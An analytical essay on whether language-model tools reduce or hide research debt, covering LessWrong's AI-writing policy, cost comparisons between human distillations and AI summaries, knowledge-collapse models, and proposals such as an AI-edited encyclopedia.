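LessWrong has taken steps that mainly affect wording. Its earlier *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* let authors put AI text in collapsible sections. It also asked them to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing and to avoid typical AI-assistant style. Moderators later concluded that the style rule had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

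The current rules, in place since March 2026, appear in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* They sort text by how much a model contributed to the words:

| Must go in a labeled block naming the model | Needs no label |
|---|---|
| Text that a model wrote entirely | A person's text with light edits by a model |
| A person's text that a model revised substantially | A person's text using facts, examples or arguments found with a model's help |
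| A model's text that a person then revised | Computer code |

Software scores the text outside each post's labeled blocks for signs of AI writing and rejects posts above a threshold. The moderators extended this to established authors and said they would lower the threshold. New users can use the blocks, but a first post that is mostly AI text is unlikely to be accepted.

The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. An author who lets a model write a confident sentence may be unable to defend it, and a model's edits can change the author's meaning without the author noticing. One moderator worried more about the site's culture and thought that more than three-quarters of users would be wrong to make language models a significant part of their writing.

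The comments on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* show how hard it is to decide what counts as AI text. Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher, dictates drafts, has Google's Gemini rewrite them in his style and edits the result. He objected that the rules would label several of his widely read posts as AI text. The moderators answered that those posts were fine and that their detector had given all four a score of zero. Another author, two-thirds of the way through a long series dictated to Claude, at first saw no problems with the method but later replaced almost every sentence by hand. That author mostly blamed the dictation for not explaining enough.

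The rules do much less about reading and framing. An author can take a topic, the main argument and every example from a chatbot, and the post needs no label if the author writes the sentences. One commenter objected that knowing a model had supplied the facts and arguments mattered far more to them than knowing who had chosen the words. They suggested flagging facts from a model that nobody had checked independently.

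## Whether these tools reduce research debt or hide it

LessWrong's rules cover published text, but much of the help readers get from language models stays in private chats. Supporters and critics of the tools disagree about how this affects research debt, partly because they have different views of where the debt lies.

If research debt is the effort that newcomers spend, the argument for the tools is short:

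1. Newcomers spend much of their effort working out what badly explained texts mean.
2. A language model can do part of that work in minutes.
3. The newcomers end up understanding the subject as well as they would have without it.
4. The tools therefore reduce the debt.

But in *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter also count as debt the lack of a well-digested public version of an idea. That supports a different argument:

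1. Everyone who enters a field starts from its public explanations.
2. A private answer leaves those explanations as they were.
3. Readers who are satisfied with private answers have less reason to write better public ones, or to ask for them.
4. The tools therefore hide the debt.

These tools could both reduce research debt and hide it, since they could save each reader time while public explanations get worse. The most disputed claims are that readers understand as much as before and that private answers reduce the demand for public explanations.

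### What a model can do about each source of debt

Poor exposition means that an important idea has no good explanation, so every reader has to struggle with the original. An EA Forum post calling for more distillers describes many technical alignment researchers as "bad-to-mediocre" at writing up their ideas, and notes that even good writers publish later if they stop to explain. One commenter asked, "At what point can large language models start to do distillation". Models can already define terms, add examples and rephrase difficult passages. But if an author never explained why an assumption matters, the model has to guess, and the reader may mistake the guess for the author's reasoning.

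Undigested ideas are harder to deal with. Most ideas start out rough and become much easier to understand once people find the right analogies and ways of thinking about them. A model can suggest an analogy in seconds, but someone who understands the idea has to check where the analogy breaks down. Olah and Carter add that some researchers have a far more developed version of an idea than they have published. If that version was never written down, a tool can't find it.

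Fields also get stuck with bad abstractions and notation because they keep the first ones developed. Olah and Carter's example is the convention that an object with extra electrons has a negative charge. A model can translate a paper into terms that one reader prefers, but that reader still needs the standard terms to follow the next paper or talk to a colleague. Replacing a bad concept requires many people to adopt the same new one.

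Olah and Carter think experts experience research debt mainly as noise, the flood of papers competing for attention. Often an expert wants only a one-sentence explanation of a paper but has to struggle through the paper to get it. A model can supply that sentence, and an expert is better able than a newcomer to notice if it is wrong.

But the same models also make papers easier to write. Suppose a researcher spends three minutes on each of 500 papers a year, or 25 hours. If a model cuts this to one minute per paper but the number of papers rises to 1,500, the researcher still spends 25 hours. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), expected that using models to generate 100 times more low-quality papers would slow science down. Papers are also harder to judge now that polished writing is a worse guide to quality.

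Raffel hopes for the opposite in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*. Researchers who have spent a year on a project understandably want to publish even a modest result. If coding agents made the same project take much less work, researchers could drop it and try for something better. Whether they do depends on what journals, conferences and employers reward, because researchers who benefit from having more papers could use the same agents to write them.

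### A comparison of the costs

Olah and Carter describe the total effort of explaining an idea to *N* people as *a* + *bN*, where *a* is the explainer's effort and *b* is the effort each reader needs to understand it. If a clearer sentence saves each of a blog post's 100,000 readers one second, it saves about 28 hours in all.

The same reasoning gives the cost of three ways for *n* people to learn a topic:

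originals = *n* × *h*

human distillation = *D* + *n* × *d*

private AI summaries = *n* × (*s* + *v*)

*h* is the time it takes to read the original texts, *D* is the time a person spends writing a distillation, and *d* is the time it takes to read it. A reader spends *s* on an AI summary and *v* on checking it. The example below uses invented figures of 200 readers, *h* = 10 hours, *D* = 150, *d* = 2, *s* = 0.5 and *v* = 2.

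| Way of learning the topic | Calculation | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the originals | 200 × 10 | 2,000 |
| Reading one human distillation | 150 + 200 × 2 | 550 |
| Reading private AI summaries and checking them | 200 × (0.5 + 2) | 500 |
| Reading private AI summaries without checking them | 200 × 0.5 | 100 |

The result depends mostly on *v*. Checked summaries and the human distillation cost the same when:

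*v* = *D*/*n* + *d* − *s* = 0.75 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.25 hours

If checking takes 15 minutes longer than in the table, the summaries lose their advantage. If a reader has to read all the originals to be sure of a summary, *v* is 10 hours and the total is 2,100 hours, which is worse than having no summaries.

The number of readers matters too, because the writer of a distillation does the work only once. With 20 readers, the distillation would take 190 hours in total and the checked summaries 50. With 2,000 readers, the distillation would take 4,150 hours and the summaries 5,000. Alignment has many narrow topics with few readers, where a private summary may be the only practical help, and a few central ideas that almost every newcomer has to learn.

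The total of 100 hours for unchecked summaries leaves out the cost of errors. If a reader has a chance *p* of relying on an error that later wastes *L* hours, and checking would catch it, checking saves time whenever:

*p* × *L* > *v*

With *L* = 10, two hours of checking is worthwhile if *p* is above 20%. Nobody knows *p* for alignment writing, since the citation audits include no rate for it. The loss may also fall on someone else, such as a colleague who builds on the mistaken claim.

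Counting hours also leaves out how much each reader learned. In several of the experiments on learning, people who read AI answers instead of sources learned less, so half an hour with a summary may not replace two hours with a good distillation.

### How the tools could reduce the debt

A chatbot can fit its explanation to one reader. In *If Not Lessons, Then What?*, Wilson (2026), who writes tutorials, believes he can explain a subject better than a model can. But he can write only one version, which takes him days, while a model can produce many variations in minutes. He compares himself to a typesetter in a world suddenly full of laser printers. He also thinks he has learned more, and faster, from working with models than he would have alone.

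Critics answer that the struggle with a text is useful in itself. The Transmitter's *Friction-maxxing in school* describes a student who began a research project thinking he knew the topic fairly well, and realized after one or two papers how much he did not know. The article expresses doubt that an AI translation of the papers would have had the same effect. This is one anecdote, and a reader can also use a chatbot to find gaps, for example by asking it for the strongest objection to an argument, but the reader has to suspect a gap before asking.

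Easier search is probably the most widely accepted benefit. A researcher can look for earlier work on an idea without knowing what other people called it, which addresses one of the complaints in the 2022 survey of alignment researchers. A commenter on Mike Caulfield's newsletter objects that the tools' errors are highly correlated. The commenter's deliberately silly example is a set of AI assistants that all have a blind spot about leopards, so everyone who relies on them overlooks leopards too.

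Correlated errors matter even if the tools make fewer errors than people. Suppose each of ten researchers has a 10% chance of missing an important paper. If their searches are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten rely on one tool with a 5% chance of missing it, the chance that all ten miss it is 5%. Each person's search has improved, but the group is far more likely to overlook the paper. Using several tools would help, as long as they do not miss the same papers.

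Models could also draft explanations for people to improve. Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, explains that each article in *Distill*, the journal that published Olah and Carter's essay, needed a visualization expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. The journal stopped publishing in 2021, largely because of burnout. If a model did the programming and wrote a first draft, so that *D* fell from 150 hours to 50, the distillation in the example would take 450 hours. This is less time than the checked private summaries take, and the result would be public.

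Olah and Carter, writing before such tools existed, argued that researchers cannot hand explanation to less skilled non-experts, because a good explanation often transforms the idea. This is also a strong objection to publishing a model's draft unedited. It is weaker when an expert uses the draft to save time on diagrams and code, though the draft may also determine the structure of the explanation before the expert has thought about it.

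### How the tools could hide the debt

The most detailed argument that private answers harm shared knowledge comes from economics. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) divides knowledge into general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one person's own situation. Good decisions need both. People who work through a problem learn about their own case and also add a little to general knowledge. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, gives the example of an engineer who fixes a rare bug. The fix helps mainly the engineer, but writing it up on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, helps others later.

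An AI tool that solves the engineer's problem directly may leave nothing to post. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, simplify the process to one equation:

*G*′ = (1 − *δ*)*G* + *λe*

*G* is the stock of general knowledge now and *G*′ is the stock in the next period. A share *δ* of the stock goes out of date each period, *e* is people's average effort to learn, and *λ* is how much each unit of effort adds. The stock is steady when *G* = *λe*/*δ*. With *δ* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.08 and *e* = 1, the steady stock is 0.8. If the tools lead people to cut their effort by a quarter, it falls to 0.6. The stock can then fall further, because people gain less from studying their own case when general knowledge is poor, so they try even less.

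In the full model, general knowledge can disappear if the tools are accurate enough and people reduce their effort sharply as accuracy rises. Economists call the strength of that response the elasticity of effort, which is 0.5 if a 10% gain in accuracy leads people to try 5% less. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the paper does not estimate this number, and that professional norms, curiosity or obligations may keep effort up. Researchers have all three, so collapse seems less likely in alignment research than among people who only want a quick answer.

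Kallel and El Louadi also criticize the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this with an extension in which AI systems generate useful data, so some general knowledge survives the collapse. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that their model has no overlapping generations, only identical groups that each choose their effort once per period. In a research field, supervisors who learned the subject without these tools are still teaching people who use them daily, which could at least slow the loss.

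The main real-world evidence is from Stack Overflow, where the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped reasoning in public, or they may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and internal wikis. Kallel and El Louadi say the central empirical challenge is telling these two possibilities apart. Doing so would be no easier in alignment, where much discussion already took place on closed chat servers.

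Private answers also make errors harder to correct. Suppose 1% of the readers of a published explanation notice a certain error and report it. With 200 readers, the chance of at least one report is:

P = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If 200 people get the same error in private summaries, about two will notice it and the other 198 will still believe it. Defenders of the tools can reply that few readers report errors. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance that any of the 200 reports the error falls to 18%. A reader with a chatbot can also ask about a doubtful claim at once, without waiting for an author to respond. But this helps only readers who doubt the claim, whereas a published correction also reaches those who suspected nothing.

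Demand for human explanations may also fall. Dynomight's *Will the explainer post go extinct?* considers seven reasons why people still read human explanations and concludes that accuracy is the main one. Another is attachment to a familiar writer. Using admittedly made-up numbers, Dynomight guesses that 40% of readers feel this attachment and that it accounts for 40% of those readers' motivation, so it would explain only about 16% of the reading. Writers also lose their advantage after publishing, because AI companies can train on good explanations.

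Dynomight expects human explainer posts to mostly disappear once models are as accurate as good human sources, and would welcome that because everyone would have better explanations of almost everything. A commenter replied that the main value of such posts is curation, since a good blogger raises interesting subjects readers would never have asked about. This matters to newcomers in alignment, who often don't know what to ask. Dynomight also notes that people who have read the same book share a vocabulary, which they would not get from separate sessions with an AI tutor. That loss affects research more than casual reading.

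The last worry is that nobody will develop better concepts. The blog post *Research debt, double distilled* (drossbucket, 2017) describes going back over known ground as a route to original research. If so, a field that leaves explanation to models could lose discoveries as well as good prose. In reply to the claim that AIs would soon write evidence reviews as well as people do, a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that the best explainers use unwritten knowledge from experience. The reader added that every explanation is also an argument about what matters in the evidence.

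Supporters can answer that this describes current models and may not remain true. The evidence so far is thin. Wen and colleagues tested whether models could reach other researchers' new ideas, but didn't test whether they could clarify an existing one. A more direct test would be to give a model and an expert the same confusing alignment post, ask each for a better definition of its main idea, and see which definition helps other researchers solve new problems.

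### An encyclopedia run by AI agents

Under one proposal, a nonprofit would publish models' explanations on a site like Wikipedia, with AI agents as the editors. It would choose the models, assign them roles according to their strengths, and give the most reliable ones the most authority over moderation. The agents could cover obscure subjects, explain them at several levels, and update pages whenever a major journal published a relevant article.

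The main argument for a site that AI agents write and edit is efficiency. Many people ask the same questions, so a powerful model could answer each one once, and people who cannot afford that model would still benefit. The site would also give researchers a record of what different models believe. If agents suddenly began editing a page on a dangerous technology, a person might notice and investigate. Known difficulties include expensive edit wars between agents and the risk that they publish dangerous information.

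Readers could correct the pages in public, which is the strongest reason to think the pages would reduce research debt. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better pooling of what people have learned always raises welfare and makes a collapse less likely. Kallel and El Louadi also prefer better pooling of validated human knowledge to the economists' other remedy, limiting the accuracy of AI advice, which the Stone Center describes as a temporary moratorium followed by a permanent cap. Kallel and El Louadi call that remedy politically infeasible. It would also suit literature tools badly, because readers would have to spend more time checking less accurate summaries.

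Public corrections work only if people make them. Oderinwale notes that most papers on alphaXiv, a site that lets readers comment on arXiv papers, have no comments. Researchers may worry that criticizing colleagues will hurt their reputation, and a better interface would not necessarily change that. Agents could search for errors instead, but they will miss mistakes that come from blind spots they share with the agents that wrote the pages.

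The design of the site matters too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) models a community in which people repeatedly adjust their beliefs toward those of others, while an AI system trains on their beliefs and feeds a combined version back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of settings. Systems that each specialize in one topic reliably improve learning, and replacing them with one general system worsens it on at least one topic. Real readers and AI systems are more complicated than this model, but the result favors a separate alignment encyclopedia with slower updates, especially if the researchers whose papers it summarizes also learn from it.

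The site would also need someone to maintain it. Longterm Wiki, the nearest existing example, is no longer actively maintained, although its pages cost only a few dollars each to write. In a comment on *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, one reader offered to take over QURI's work, though mainly as a fallback if other plans failed. Even if agents kept every page up to date, a person or institution would have to pay for the agents and decide how to handle disputed claims.

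A smaller version already exists for individuals. Nous Research's *Llm Wiki* is a set of instructions that has an AI agent build a lasting collection of linked notes, following a pattern from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent can reuse what it has already put together, whereas ordinary retrieval starts again with every question. A research group could share such a collection and correct it as they read. But an error in one note can spread to later notes that draw on it, and a private collection doesn't help newcomers outside the group.

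### Summaries as a first orientation

Another compromise is to use AI summaries only to decide what to read. *hmijail's quick takes* asks when citing a language model is acceptable and points to the usual practice with Wikipedia, where careful readers check the sources. Buteau's *Lessons from Neel Nanda* quotes similar advice for people starting out in interpretability. For a deep dive, Nanda writes, "you need to actually read the paper", with a chatbot open to answer questions whenever something is confusing.

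Using models for orientation depends on them getting the overall picture right, and users disagree about whether they do. Some think a model may invent details but will usually describe a field's main structure as experts see it. One person who relied on models for a research project in early 2025 later read further without them and concluded that the big picture had been the misleading part. Models have improved since, but a newcomer still cannot easily tell when an overview is wrong, and a bad one affects every later choice of what to read.

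If a share *f* of the readers go on to the original texts, the cost is:

orientation = *n* × (*s* + *f* × *h*)

With the earlier figures and *f* = 0.2, this comes to 500 hours, the same as having all 200 readers check their summaries. But in this case forty people would know the originals well, and the other 160 would have only an unchecked overview. If those forty read the human distillation instead, the total would be 330 hours, including the 150 spent writing it.
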